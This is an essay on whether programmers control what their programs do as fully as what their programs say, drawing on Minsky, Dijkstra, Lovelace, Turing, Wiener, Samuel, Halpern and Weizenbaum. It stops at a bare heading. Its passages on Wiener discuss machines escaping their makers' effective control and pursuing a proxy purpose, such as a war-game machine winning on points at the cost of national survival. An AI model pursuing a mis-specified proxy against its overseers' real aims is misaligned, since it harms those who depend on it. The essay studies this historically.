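# Whether programmers' control over what a program says differs from control over what it does

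## What are a program's text and its execution, and what is it to control them?

A computer program is a set of instructions that a programmer writes for a machine in an artificial language with a strict grammar. The program's text is a document that anyone can print, copy or edit. Its execution is an event in which a particular computer carries out the instructions, which takes time and then ends. Programmers control every character of the text, but people have long disputed how much control over the execution this gives them. People assume an answer when they repeat the popular sayings that computers do only what they are told and that they can be made to do anything.

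A program's text is a document, also called its source code. What a program "says" is a figure of speech for this text, not for the words that appear on a screen during a run, which are the program's output. A processor usually cannot run the text directly. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article by Nicola Angius, Giuseppe Primiero and Raymond Turner, explains that a compiler, itself a program, normally translates the text into the elementary operations that a particular type of processor can perform. Different compilers can translate the same text for different types of machine.

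An execution is one run of the program on one machine with one set of inputs. Inputs are data that can differ from run to run while the text stays the same, such as a number someone types or a thermometer reading. Some programs, such as one that lists the prime numbers, need no inputs.

A program's behaviour is whatever the machine does during the run, including its effects on things outside the machine. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2015) recalls a demonstration in which a program directed a robot to pick up blocks and stack them. One block was out of place, so the robot picked it up and dropped it, while the program continued to run "perfectly". Rapaport leaves open whether the program behaved as intended, but dropping the block was part of its behaviour either way.

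People judge whether a run succeeded by comparing it with a specification, a statement of what the program should do that is separate from the text. Turner's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing it describes. If the two disagree, the program is at fault and somebody has to change it. By contrast, if a model of the weather disagrees with the weather, the model has to change. In practice people also revise specifications, when a requirement costs too much or misstates what the customer wanted. A text that departs from its specification has a bug. The text in turn sets a standard for the machine, which is malfunctioning if it departs from the text.

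A program's specification can be very different from its text. For example, the square root of *x* is the number *y*, zero or greater, for which *y*² = *x*. This is a complete specification, but it is useless as a program's text because it doesn't say how to find *y*, which the programmer has to work out. The Source Academy's *SICP Comparison Edition*, an online version of the programming textbook by Harold Abelson and Gerald Sussman, uses this example to distinguish describing a thing's properties from describing how to do something.

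### Minsky's square-root program

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, printed one such recipe in an essay against the first of the two popular sayings. The program in Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, goes back to Isaac Newton. It takes a number X as input. Put into plain words, the text runs:

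1. Let R be 1.
2. Replace R by the average of R and X/R.
3. Let V be X minus R squared.
4. If V is more than 0.001 away from zero, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, print V.

R is the current guess at the root. If R is too large, then X/R is too small, and their average is closer to the root. V measures how far R² is from X. Here is what happens with three inputs.

| Input X | R after each pass | V when the program stops | True square root |
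|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5, 1.4167, 1.41422 | −0.000006 | 1.41421 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5001, 0.2501, 0.1253, 0.0630, 0.0323 | −0.00094 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0, then a division by zero | the test never succeeds | no real root |

The run for 2 works as hoped, but the run for 0.0001 stops at 0.0323, more than three times the correct root of 0.01. The program still followed its steps correctly, because step 4 only requires the square of the guess to be within 0.001 of the input, and the square of 0.0323 is about 0.00104. Abelson and Sussman's textbook has a square-root program with the same threshold and includes an exercise on its failure for small numbers. A worked answer, *Exercise 1.7*, gives 0.032 for this input.

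With X = −1, the first pass averages 1 and −1, which sets R to zero, and the second pass has to divide by R. The text has no instruction for this case, so what a machine does depends on how its makers designed its arithmetic.

In the web transcription of Minsky's essay, step 5 also seems to print the wrong variable. Minsky introduces the program as one that "will compute an approximation to the square root of X", and he writes of its reaching an acceptable value of R, so R is plainly the number he wanted to see. Yet the line prints V, the leftover error. The slip may be Minsky's or a transcriber's. Either way, a machine running the text as it stands would print roughly −0.000006 for the input 2. A human reader corrects the line without noticing, because they know what the program is for, while the machine executes the line as written.

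The table also contains numbers that no programmer wrote. Step 2 appears once in the text, but the machine performs it three times for X = 2 and five times for X = 0.0001. In *A Case against the GO TO Statement* (1968), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra emphasized this difference between a program, which is spread out in text space, and the process, which is spread out in time. To specify how far a run has got, one must give both the line of text and the repetition the machine is on. Dijkstra called the repetition count a dynamic index and observed that its value lies "outside programmer's control", since the run generates it whether or not the programmer wants it to.

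The count matters because we can't interpret a variable's value without it. R is a square root only at the end of a successful run, and before then it is an intermediate value. Dijkstra gives the example of a program that counts people entering a room by adding one to *n* at each arrival. After someone walks in but before the machine does the addition, *n* is one too low, even though the program is working correctly.

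Dijkstra advised programmers to keep the correspondence between a program's text and its process as simple as possible, because people are good at grasping fixed relations and rather bad at picturing things that unfold in time. He based this advice on the view that the process is the true subject matter of programmers' work, since it is the process that has to satisfy the specification. Programmers finish their work when they have written the text, and they leave the making of the process to the machine.

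### Four things that "control" can mean

In ordinary speech, a person controls a thing if it does what the person wants because the person wants it. This definition is precise enough for a car or a pencil, but for a program it combines four relations that different people can hold separately.

Choosing the text is the plainest kind of control. Minsky could have written 0.01 or 0.000001 in step 4, and the choice was Minsky's alone. The language's grammar narrows the choice a little, since a misspelt instruction will stop a program from running. But Minsky points out that people designed the grammar too, and that it leaves the content free. Within the grammar, a lone author controls the text as fully as a novelist controls a sentence.

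Determination is the relation in which text, machine and inputs together fix the behaviour. When the square-root program runs twice on the same machine with X = 2, R passes through the same three values both times. Changing the 0.001 to 0.01 ends the run one pass sooner, at 1.4167. So the text has a definite effect on the behaviour, but it does not fix the behaviour alone. The same text produced all three rows of the table, which differed because the inputs did. The programmer supplies only the text, while whoever is at the keyboard supplies the input and somebody else supplies the machine.

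An execution can also be determined without anyone knowing what it will be. The five passes for X = 0.0001 were settled once the text, the machine and the input were fixed, even if nobody had ever worked them out.

Foreseeing what a program will do takes work. A person can do the computation on paper for a single input, but knowing what the program will do for every input takes mathematics. Minsky writes that each line of the program is perfectly clear, but that only an analysis will show that the run ends. Until someone has done that analysis, he says, the program expresses "a useful but poorly understood idea."

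In this case the analysis is short. Let *r* be the true root of a positive X. One pass of step 2 gives

new R − *r* = (R − *r*)² / 2R.

The right-hand side is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative. R is therefore never below the root after the first pass. If R is above the root, then R − *r* is smaller than R, so the next pass cuts the error by more than half. R therefore approaches the root, V approaches zero, and the program must stop (assuming exact arithmetic, which real machines do not do).

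The same algebra explains the trouble with small numbers. Step 4 accepts any R whose square exceeds X by no more than 0.001. For X = 2, that allows an error in R of less than 0.0004, but for X = 0.0001, it accepts every guess from 0.01 up to 0.0332. Negative inputs are worse than the table suggests. A square is never negative, so when X is below zero, X − R² can never be nearer to zero than X itself, and for −1 or −2 the test in step 4 cannot succeed. With −1, the division by zero at least ends the run. With −2, the guesses go −0.5, 1.75, 0.30, −3.14 and so on without settling or reaching zero, and in exact arithmetic the run never ends.

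All of this could have been discovered in 1967 from a text of a few lines, though a reader could agree with every line and still miss it. Someone who did not write a program may foresee its behaviour better than its author, as a mathematician might here. Foresight alone does not change what the program does, but it lets a programmer who knows what each candidate text would do choose one for its effects. Without that knowledge, the programmer can still choose the text but can only hope that it behaves as intended.

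Correction happens after the program starts running, when someone dislikes what it does and stops the machine or edits the text. A programmer who sees the program give −0.000006 as the square root of 2 will look at the last line and change a V to an R. This takes no foresight, and much programming is done this way, but someone has to notice the error. With the last line repaired, the program gives 0.0323 as the square root of 0.0001. That answer is small and plausible, so only someone who already knows the root, or squares the answer to check, will notice that it is wrong.

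A correction may also fix less than it seems to. Tightening the threshold from 0.001 to 0.000001 lets the program find the root of 0.0001 accurately, reaching 0.0100007 after nine passes. But given 0.0000000001, whose root is 0.00001, the corrected program stops at about 0.00098, nearly a hundred times too high. The same fault now affects smaller numbers. Someone who had done the algebra would have made the threshold shrink along with X. Some behaviour also can't be undone by the time anyone sees it. A correction could let Rapaport's robot pick up the next block properly, but the first block would still be on the floor.

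Abelson and Sussman open their textbook by comparing programs to a sorcerer's spells, and within a few sentences they touch on all four relations without naming them. People compose the spells from symbols, and a correctly working computer carries them out "precisely and accurately". Small errors can have "complex and unanticipated consequences", so novices must learn to anticipate them. In Source Academy's text, master engineers can picture their systems' behaviour in advance, and they build the systems so that unexpected problems are not catastrophic and they can remove the bugs. Even these engineers are only "reasonably sure" of what their programs will do.

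### The "only" claim and the "anything" claim

The first popular saying, the "only" claim, is that computers do only what they are told. Minsky, who attacks the claim, gives its usual wording as "It can do only exactly what it is told." People generally bring it up to deny that a machine has some quality, such as originality, or to reassure someone.

Programmers seem to control what a program does simply because they wrote it. A machine has no wishes that could override its instructions. Every operation it performs traces back to a line of text that a person wrote, so on this view, somebody told the computer to do whatever it does. When the square-root program stopped at 0.0323, for example, it was following step 4 exactly.

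"Told" may mean here that the program's behaviour never departs from the written instructions, or that it never departs from what the author had in mind. The second claim is much stronger, and it is what the saying has to mean if it is to reassure anyone. Minsky judged the saying perfectly true in one sense and absolutely false in another.

The "anything" claim is that computers can be made to do anything. It also starts from the programmer's authorship of the text, and emphasizes the freedom this gives. The programmer may write any text the grammar allows, and the machine will carry it out, so it seems that any task can be done by writing the right text, and that any program that falls short can be replaced by a better one. A screwdriver is good for little besides driving screws, while the same computer can do payroll and play chess with only the text changed. Minsky partly agrees with this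 view. He calls the flexibility of programming "unsurpassed" and compares the computer to a violin, which sounds terrible in a novice's hands through no fault of the instrument. But he also says that using this flexibility takes tremendous skill, and that it may be very hard to confine a program's behaviour to the range its author would accept.

This claim, too, has a modest reading and an ambitious one. The modest reading is that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone writes down in full. The ambitious reading is that for any result a person might want from a computer, there is a text that would produce it, and a programmer with enough skill and patience could find that text.

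## Can anything come out of a program that was not put into it?

The "only" claim is about a century older than electronic computers. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the English mathematician Ada Lovelace discussed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. To warn readers against exaggerating its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

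Mark Halpern, a critic of the idea that computers think, argues in The American Scholar that the second sentence makes two claims: computers can perform only those tasks for which people can write instructions, and they can perform all such tasks. Halpern thinks people keep being astonished by computers because they have neglected the "all" half. Each new feat shows that somebody has worked out a new procedure, while the machine still just executes procedures. This "all" claim is weaker than the "anything" claim, because it covers only the tasks that people already know how to instruct a computer to do.

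Lovelace didn't write the word "only". The mathematician Alan Turing pointed this out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Halpern calls the hint "shabby", because Turing includes the "only" when he paraphrases her elsewhere in the paper. On the wording, Halpern has the better case. Lovelace's next sentence denies that the Engine can anticipate any truth, which would be odd to add if she had meant to leave room for originality.

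The verb in her sentence is a bigger problem than the missing adverb, because what we *know how to order* is narrower than what we *tell* a machine to do. Turing observes that most of the programs we could put into a machine would make it do something that we can't make sense of or that looks random to us. Anyone can type such a program without knowing how to order anything in particular. Minsky's square-root program is a small example. Given −2, the machine kept averaging as instructed and its guesses never settled, which nobody had set out to order. The machine followed its program exactly and still did something the programmer had not known how to order.

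Lovelace herself expected the Engine to lead to new knowledge. In the continuation of the passage, which Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reproduces, she predicts that it will have an "indirect and reciprocal influence" on science. On her account, the people who write for the machine make the discoveries, because they have to rearrange their formulas to suit it, and doing so throws new light on the subject.

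### Turing's surprises

Turing recasts Lovelace's objection as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he replies that machines surprise him all the time. He says this is because he doesn't do enough calculation to know what to expect, or does it in a hurry and takes risks, assuming for example that the voltage in one place is the same as in another. By the time he has done the experiment, he has forgotten the assumption, and the result surprises him.

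Turing blames the contrary view on a fallacy that he says philosophers and mathematicians are particularly prone to. They assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were so, anyone who had read the axioms of geometry would already know the theorems, and a programmer who had written a program would know what it would do on every run. Turing adds that people who make this assumption see no value in merely working out consequences, which is most of what a computer does.

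Turing set up a small program on the computer at Manchester that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Someone with the program's text and enough patience could have worked out any answer on paper, so the behaviour was fixed, even though an observer who saw only the replies had no way to foresee it.

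In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, the law and ethics scholar Sylvie Delacroix (2021) objects that Turing changed the subject to surprise, which Lovelace never mentioned when she wrote about originating things. A rainbow can surprise people without having originated anything, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise them. Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, which arise because people can store and process only a limited amount of data, from surprises that make them revise their understanding of something. Turing's example of the voltages is a trivial surprise in this sense.

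Delacroix applies the distinction to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go and became famous for move 37 of one game. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it made experts rethink their strategy. She still denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The move was one of a vast number that the rules already allowed, and she credits the experts who saw what it meant. In her view, originating something requires understanding what other people expect well enough to challenge it and still make sense to them.

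Turing (1951) had a simpler test in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC talk given in May of that year. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than that its behaviour was "implicit in the programme" and the originality all ours. But such behaviour is both unanticipated and implicit in the program's text and inputs. Turing and Delacroix disagree about which of these facts should decide who gets the credit.

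Delacroix seems right that surprise is poor evidence of originality, but surprise is more useful than originality for judging control. Programmers who are surprised by their own program did not foresee what it would do, whoever deserves the credit for it. Even a trivial surprise can matter, because a wrong assumption about a voltage can wreck an experiment as thoroughly as a deep misunderstanding can.

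### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, turned the argument from originality to control. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article, published in *Science*, starts from an attitude he ascribes to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People often take this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in at any time and change what it does. Wiener rejects the whole attitude, but he argues mainly against this inference.

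Wiener first concedes that we may in principle be able to understand, sooner or later, the behaviour of any machine we can build. But within a limited range, machines act far faster than people do, so people may not understand how a machine is doing its task until long after it has finished. Their criticism would then be correct but too late to be useful. Wiener compares them to a driver who reacts too slowly and hits a wall before stopping the car.

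Wiener's main evidence comes from programs that play checkers, the best known of which was the work of Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. In Wiener's description, the simplest game-playing program scores every legal move on factors such as the pieces won or lost, the command of the board and the freedom to move. It multiplies each factor by a number that represents its importance, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops playing from time to time and reviews the record of past games to find which importance numbers would have fitted the won games best. It then continues playing with the new numbers.

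Wiener gives some sample figures in *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated August 1963). The numbers for command, mobility and pieces might have been 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. To see the difference, suppose one move gains only one unit of command, while another gains two units of mobility and one piece.

| Importance of command, mobility, pieces | Score of the first move | Score of the second move | Move played |
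|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 4 | 9 | 8 + 4 = 12 | second |
| 10, 3, 2 | 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 | first |

Nobody has edited the text between the two rows. It still tells the machine to play the move with the highest score, but the machine now plays a different move because of its past games. Turing had already addressed the apparent paradox of a machine that follows fixed rules and yet changes its rules. In his answer, the fixed rules describe how the machine will react whatever its history, and learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. In the checkers program, the fixed rules are the text and the temporary ones are the importance numbers. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

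Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs were markedly better at checkers than their programmers. He concludes that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, which is more than the evidence supports. A teacher whose pupil wins at checkers hasn't lost control of the pupil, and Samuel could switch the machine off at any time. In the book's more careful account, Samuel's program beat him rather consistently for a considerable period, but he was no expert to begin with, and after some further instruction and practice he could beat it again.

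The defeats do show that Samuel lacked foresight. In the book, Wiener considers the reply that the designer built all this unexpected intelligence into the machine. He accepts this in one sense, but denies that the designer must have foreseen all the machine's new habits, since otherwise "he should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation." This is a good argument, because someone who knew how the program would answer every move could search its answers for a line of play that beats it.

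Wiener's 1960 article then turns to correction. People act by feedback: they do something, sense the result and adjust. So being able to change a machine's course isn't enough, because we may lack the information we need to know when to do it. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia. Patients may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but they can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies. He says that this can be as great a deprivation as paralysis. Someone who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to use it is in much the same state.

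His example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could presumably have stopped the factory on any day of those six months, so speed is not really the problem. The owner lacked a reason to stop it. Maximum productivity had been a convenient stand-in for profit, but making more bottles no longer increased profit once the customers had all they wanted.

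Wiener writes that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, the purpose they give it had better be the one they "really desire" and not merely "a colorful imitation of it". His gravest example is a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener doesn't deny that people put the purpose into the machine, but he worries that they will put in the wrong one.

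Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960 and defended the saying itself. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It does not work by magic, it has no will, and nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. The machine can do none of this until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. Anyone who thinks otherwise, Samuel wrote, must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

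Part of Wiener's article does invite this answer. Wiener compares machines to slaves, whose master wants them to be both completely intelligent and completely obedient but cannot have both. He also fears that machines may come to dominate people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. If domination requires a will, Arthur Samuel's denial is relevant. But the bottle factory doesn't need a will to ruin its owner, and the machine doesn't need one to win the war game.

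Samuel and Wiener agreed on this more than their tone suggests. In 1981 Samuel drafted comments on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s, before the exchange in *Science*. Wiener had said there that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", to which machines gave material form, and not in any independent will. Samuel (1981) judged this conclusion still valid. He also accused the later Wiener of an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation, and complained in one draft of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". The bankrupt bottle maker surely shows man's failings, and Wiener could have agreed. But the danger isn't necessarily small just because people are at fault. Samuel thought it was small for a separate reason, which was that by 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and Wiener's fears had mostly not come true.

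The weak point in the 1960 reply is the idea of subsidiary intentions. Samuel wrote the rule by which his program revised its importance numbers. He intended the program to find good numbers, but it is a stretch to say that he intended command to count for exactly 10. The factory example shows the problem more clearly. The owner specifies maximum productivity, and it follows that the factory should keep making bottles when the warehouse is full. By Samuel's formula, making those unsold bottles carries out a subsidiary intention of the owner's, but the owner would disagree. The formula derives intentions from what people specify, which is often different from what they want.

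### Three senses of "put in"

Samuel and Wiener could both be right because "put in" has several meanings. It can mean that the program's text implies the behaviour, given the machine and the inputs, that the programmer knew the behaviour would happen, or that the programmer intended it. Whether a behaviour in this debate counts as put in depends on which meaning is used.

| Behaviour | Did the text, machine and inputs imply it? | Did the programmer know of it in advance? | Did the programmer intend it? |
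|---|---|---|---|
| The checkers program plays well enough to beat Samuel | Yes | Not in detail | Yes, as a general aim |
| The checkers program is clumsy late in the game | Yes | Possibly | No |
| A geometry program finds an unexpected proof | Yes | No | Only that it should find some proof |
| The factory makes bottles that nobody will buy | Yes | No | No |

Samuel is right if "put in" means "implied". Everything a working machine produces follows from its program text, its construction and its inputs. But this is true of every row in the table. The ruinous bottles followed from the program as strictly as the useful ones did, so the saying, read this way, gives a worried owner no reassurance.

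Even here the programmer is not the only one who puts things in. Wiener notes that a learning machine "absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponent". Two copies of the same checkers text, one of which played only beginners and the other only experts, would probably end up with different importance numbers and choose different moves. Part of what comes out of each copy came from its opponents, after the programmer had finished work. (Present-day AI systems owe far more than this to the data that developers train them on.)

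Turing and Wiener are right if "put in" means "known". In 1962 the British statistician I. J. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, called it a cliché that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. He wrote that the cliché had been useful for explaining computers to newcomers but had "begun to wear thin" now that programs played checkers and proved theorems. Some of their proofs were better than any the programmers would have thought of.

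Good's example is a proof that the two base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Call the base corners A and B and the top corner O, so that OA equals OB. A common schoolbook proof draws a line from O down to the base and compares the two halves. The computer's proof needs no extra line, because it compares the triangle with its own mirror image. In triangles AOB and BOA, OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same, so the triangles are congruent and the angle at A equals the angle at B. Pappus of Alexandria had found this proof in antiquity, but it was new to the programmers, which is what matters for the question of what they had foreseen.

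Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) quotes an unnamed AI researcher on why programmers may not know what their programs will do. Programmers who can write general instructions for adapting to circumstances can't necessarily grasp what will happen after millions of operations and many encounters with the outside world. The researcher calls it indubitably true that computers do only what they are programmed to do, but adds that the statement "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it," including the idea that programmers can accurately predict what their programs will do.

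In a note to his essay, Good remarks that people tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. If so, whether a machine "judges" depends partly on how well people understand it. If a mathematician later worked out the logic, the decision would no longer count as a judgement, although the machine had not changed. Halpern, who disagrees with Good about nearly everything else, similarly observes that people stop calling a program "AI" once its novelty has worn off.

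If "put in" means "intended", neither side is entirely right. Samuel wanted a program that played well, and he got one. He could intend this without knowing which moves it would play, much as a person can intend to have a house built without knowing how to lay a brick. A programmer can also foresee a result without intending it. Wiener explains that the checkers programs were clumsy late in the game because they used the same strategy throughout, and a strategy for a crowded board works badly on a nearly empty one. A programmer might know this and put up with it until there was time to write something better. The unsold bottles are the worst case, since the owner neither expected nor wanted them.

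The saying is true without exception only in the first sense, though people take comfort from it in this last one. Even in the first sense, it doesn't limit the machine much. The computer scientist Bertram Raphael (1977), in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 2*, accepts Lovelace's argument as literally true but denies that it is a real restriction.

### Is the loss of control only ignorance?

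Someone could accept all of this and still deny that there are two kinds of control, on the grounds that a program's behaviour depends only on its text, the machine and the inputs. Changing the behaviour means changing one of these, and the programmer's part is the text. On this view, programmers never had a separate control over execution that they could lose. When a program surprises its author, the author has not worked out what the text implies.

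Turing mentions x² − 40x − 11 = 0 as a problem that a computer might be solving. Whoever chooses the numbers 40 and 11 also determines the solutions, about 40.27 and −0.27, even if they don't know what the solutions are. It would be strange to say that they control the numbers in the equation but lack a separate power over its solutions.

This view has much in its favour. It explains why analysis can improve a programmer's position even when the text hasn't changed, as the algebra did for the square-root program. It doesn't require the machine to have a will. It also covers the programs that Minsky and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote about, which had grown until nobody understood them, because it applies however great the ignorance is.

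Halpern applies the same view to the fear that robots will soon make decisions of their own. He agrees that if a designer puts enough layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does, it may become impossible to foresee how the robot will handle a particular situation. Observers, and sometimes the designer, then say that the robot is deciding. Halpern thinks that speed has fooled them, as it does when a projector shows still photographs fast enough that they seem to move. In his view, the robot is carrying out programmed steps faster than anyone can follow.

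Halpern gives a case from 1984, when Reagan administration officials told a Senate subcommittee about a planned system of orbiting lasers. The lasers would have to disable Soviet missiles so soon after launch that the president might need to leave the decision to a computer. The senators were outraged. In Halpern's opinion, both sides had misdescribed the choice, because the president would be deciding either way, whether by giving the orders on the spot or by switching on a system that already contained them.

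Halpern therefore holds people responsible, never the robot. A robot that kills someone does so because its program caused it to, whether or not the programmer intended this. The programmer may be long gone, impossible to identify, or horrified by the result. But if anyone is responsible, it is the programmer, or the commander who sent the robot into a situation that called for common sense, knowing that robots have none.

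The weakness of the ignorance view lies in the word "only", because a lack of knowledge can be enough to stop people from getting what they want. Someone who wants an equation whose solutions are 3 and 7 can write x² − 10x + 21 = 0, because the solutions have to add up to 10 and multiply to 21. Someone who doesn't know this rule is free to write any numbers in the equation, but will get 3 and 7 only by luck. Wiener's patients with ataxia also lack only information, and they fall over because they lack it.

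The same goes for Halpern's account of the lasers. Orders that a president approved months earlier can draw only on what people had foreseen by then, whereas a president who decides during an attack can also use what the radar shows. Halpern knows this and sets out the trade-off fairly. Designers can work calmly, with advice and time for testing, but may cause a disaster if they overlook something important. Operators can respond to the situation in front of them, but they may be panicking. He would let an operator control a drone strike up to the last second. In missile defence, he thinks nobody could make improvements at the moment of use, so people's lives will depend on what the designers built in.

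Halpern's conclusion about responsibility also does not show that anybody was in control. He holds programmers responsible for things they caused "inadvertently", without foreseeing them. His commander is to blame for using a machine while knowing that it might meet a situation it could not handle. People can be responsible because they went ahead without control. Wiener would have agreed about where the blame belongs. When U.S. News & World Report asked him, in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might one day get the upper hand, he answered that the danger was real and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness."

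## How do programmers lose control of programs they wrote themselves?

Samuel's checkers program changed its own importance numbers as it played, which partly explains why Samuel did not know what it would do next. But programmers also lose track of programs that don't learn, even though people wrote every rule in them. In the essay that contains the square-root program, Minsky described how this happens. He thought most computer experts had overlooked it because they confused a program's form with its content.

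The form is the grammar, which is so strict that people infer that anyone who gets a program to run must have a precise idea of what it will do. Minsky answers that poets would not become more precise if they had to write in units of fourteen lines. In FORTRAN, a common language of the time, a programmer must write GO TO, not USE, to make the machine jump to another part of the program, but the grammar doesn't help the programmer decide whether the jump is a good idea. Weizenbaum, who also taught at MIT, agreed. In a passage from his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted by the blogger Natalie, he notes that many professional programmers blame rigid languages for the difficulty of their craft, and he thinks they are mistaken.

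### Minsky's courts and patches

Minsky's longest example is a question-answering program that Bertram Raphael wrote for a 1964 dissertation. A user typed in facts in simple English and then asked about them. The word "has" caused trouble, because "the saw has a chain" means that the chain is part of the saw, while "Dick has a chain" means that Dick owns one. Raphael's program settled the meaning of "x has y" roughly like this:

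1. Look for a stored fact that makes y part of something, and for one that gives y an owner.
2. If only one kind of fact turns up, use that meaning. If neither does, ask the user to rephrase.
3. If both turn up, check whether x belongs with the things that have y as a part or with the things that own y. If this doesn't settle the matter, ask the user to rephrase.

Suppose the program has stored only that a chain is part of a bicycle. When the user types that a power saw has a chain, the program rightly makes the chain part of the saw. When the user types that Dick has a chain, the program makes the chain part of Dick. Raphael, who wrote the program, knew that this could happen, and that it wouldn't if the user had first mentioned that John owns a chain. So although he understood the rule completely, whether its results make sense depends on the order in which somebody else types sentences.

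Minsky compares this piece of the program to a small court that weighs the evidence whenever another part of the program runs into an ambiguity. A large program has many such courts, and each can call on others. The programmer wrote the rules for these calls but has only a sketchy idea of when any one court will be called on. If a program has ten courts and each can call on any of the other nine, there are 65,610 possible chains of five, although the programmer has written only ten pieces of text. Minsky doesn't expect greater care to solve this, because however hard programmers try, they can rarely picture all the interactions in advance, which he says is why they need computers.

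Repairs can make a program worse. In a 1966 dissertation, Warren Teitelman described PILOT, a system that let programmers change a program by typing in advice. One of the programs dealt with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, the missionaries there get eaten. Teitelman's first version let this happen, so he added advice to the part of the program that measured progress. The program was now to reject a move if there were missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank.

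The advice is correct, but only because there are equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals, three of each. If one bank has more missionaries than cannibals, the other has fewer, so when there are missionaries on both banks, only equal numbers are safe. With a fourth cannibal, the same advice would accept a position with one missionary and one cannibal on the first bank, and two missionaries and three cannibals on the other. A colleague who later adapted the program to a bigger party would find no warning of this in the text.

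Minsky worries that people can type such advice without knowing how the progress measure works or where it is in the program. Other advice may already have changed the measure, or may keep it from running in some situations, and then a missionary still gets eaten. The programmer can then study the whole program and repair the real fault, or can add more advice to cover the bad case, which is less work. After enough of these half-understood patches, Minsky writes, the programmer can no longer predict what will happen and "begins to hope instead of know".

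Minsky expected this to become much worse with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Each would test a shared program on different examples and independently add advice to it. The program might keep improving while none of them understood all of it. He saw this as the real trouble with saying that a program only does what its programmer told it to do, since "there isn't any one programmer."

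That answer is a bigger problem for the wording of the "only" claim than for its substance. A defender could change "its programmer" to "its programmers", since somebody still typed each line. But people who find the saying reassuring usually imagine one person whose intentions the whole program carries out. In a program of this kind, nobody intended the combination of patches that the contributors wrote separately.

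### Weizenbaum's lawgiver

Weizenbaum (1975), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (*Partisan Review*), gives a similar account of patching but begins with the programmer's power. The physical machine has to obey the laws of nature, but he argues that these matter no more to the program than a chess player's grip on the bishop matters to the game. A programmer can create a world without gravity, or an economy in which prices rise as goods become plentiful, and is the only one who sets its laws. He contrasts this with engineering, where a device may fail because of some undiscovered fact about nature. When a program fails, programmers may have misread a manual or misunderstood the computer system, but otherwise they can look for the fault only in the game they made up.

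Weizenbaum writes that programs "act out their programmed scripts" and that no emperor ever had such absolute authority over his troops as a programmer has over programs. He expects this power to corrupt, and gives the compulsive programmer as his example. He describes bright young men with sunken eyes in computer centres all over the world, who work at their consoles for twenty or thirty hours at a time and live on coffee, Cokes and sandwiches. An ordinary professional wants to solve a problem, plans the program before going near the machine, and investigates failures with careful hypotheses and experiments. The compulsive programmer mainly wants to be at the computer. In the book version of the essay, Weizenbaum (1976) says that compulsive programmers almost never document their work, so a computer centre may keep one on for the same reason a bank might keep an employee who alone knows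 the combination to the safe.

Weizenbaum describes compulsive programmers as superb technicians who have no theory of what they are building. When one part of a system fails, he says, they patch it until the visible trouble goes away. The system becomes a more or less chaotic collection of parts, and people can discover how these affect each other "only piecemeal and by experiment". Since the parts interact almost by accident, any change makes some of them fail, so programmers damage the system when they try to improve it.

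Weizenbaum offers little support for this portrait beyond his claim that people at computing installations everywhere would recognize it. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and had drafted a hostile review of the book, reasonably asked him in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) to name a compulsive programmer or two, or else to say how many worked in two of MIT's laboratories. In his essay, Weizenbaum also concedes in brackets that not all hackers are compulsive, and that few of the time-sharing systems, compilers and graphics systems of the day would exist without hackers' often highly creative work.

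### The bind

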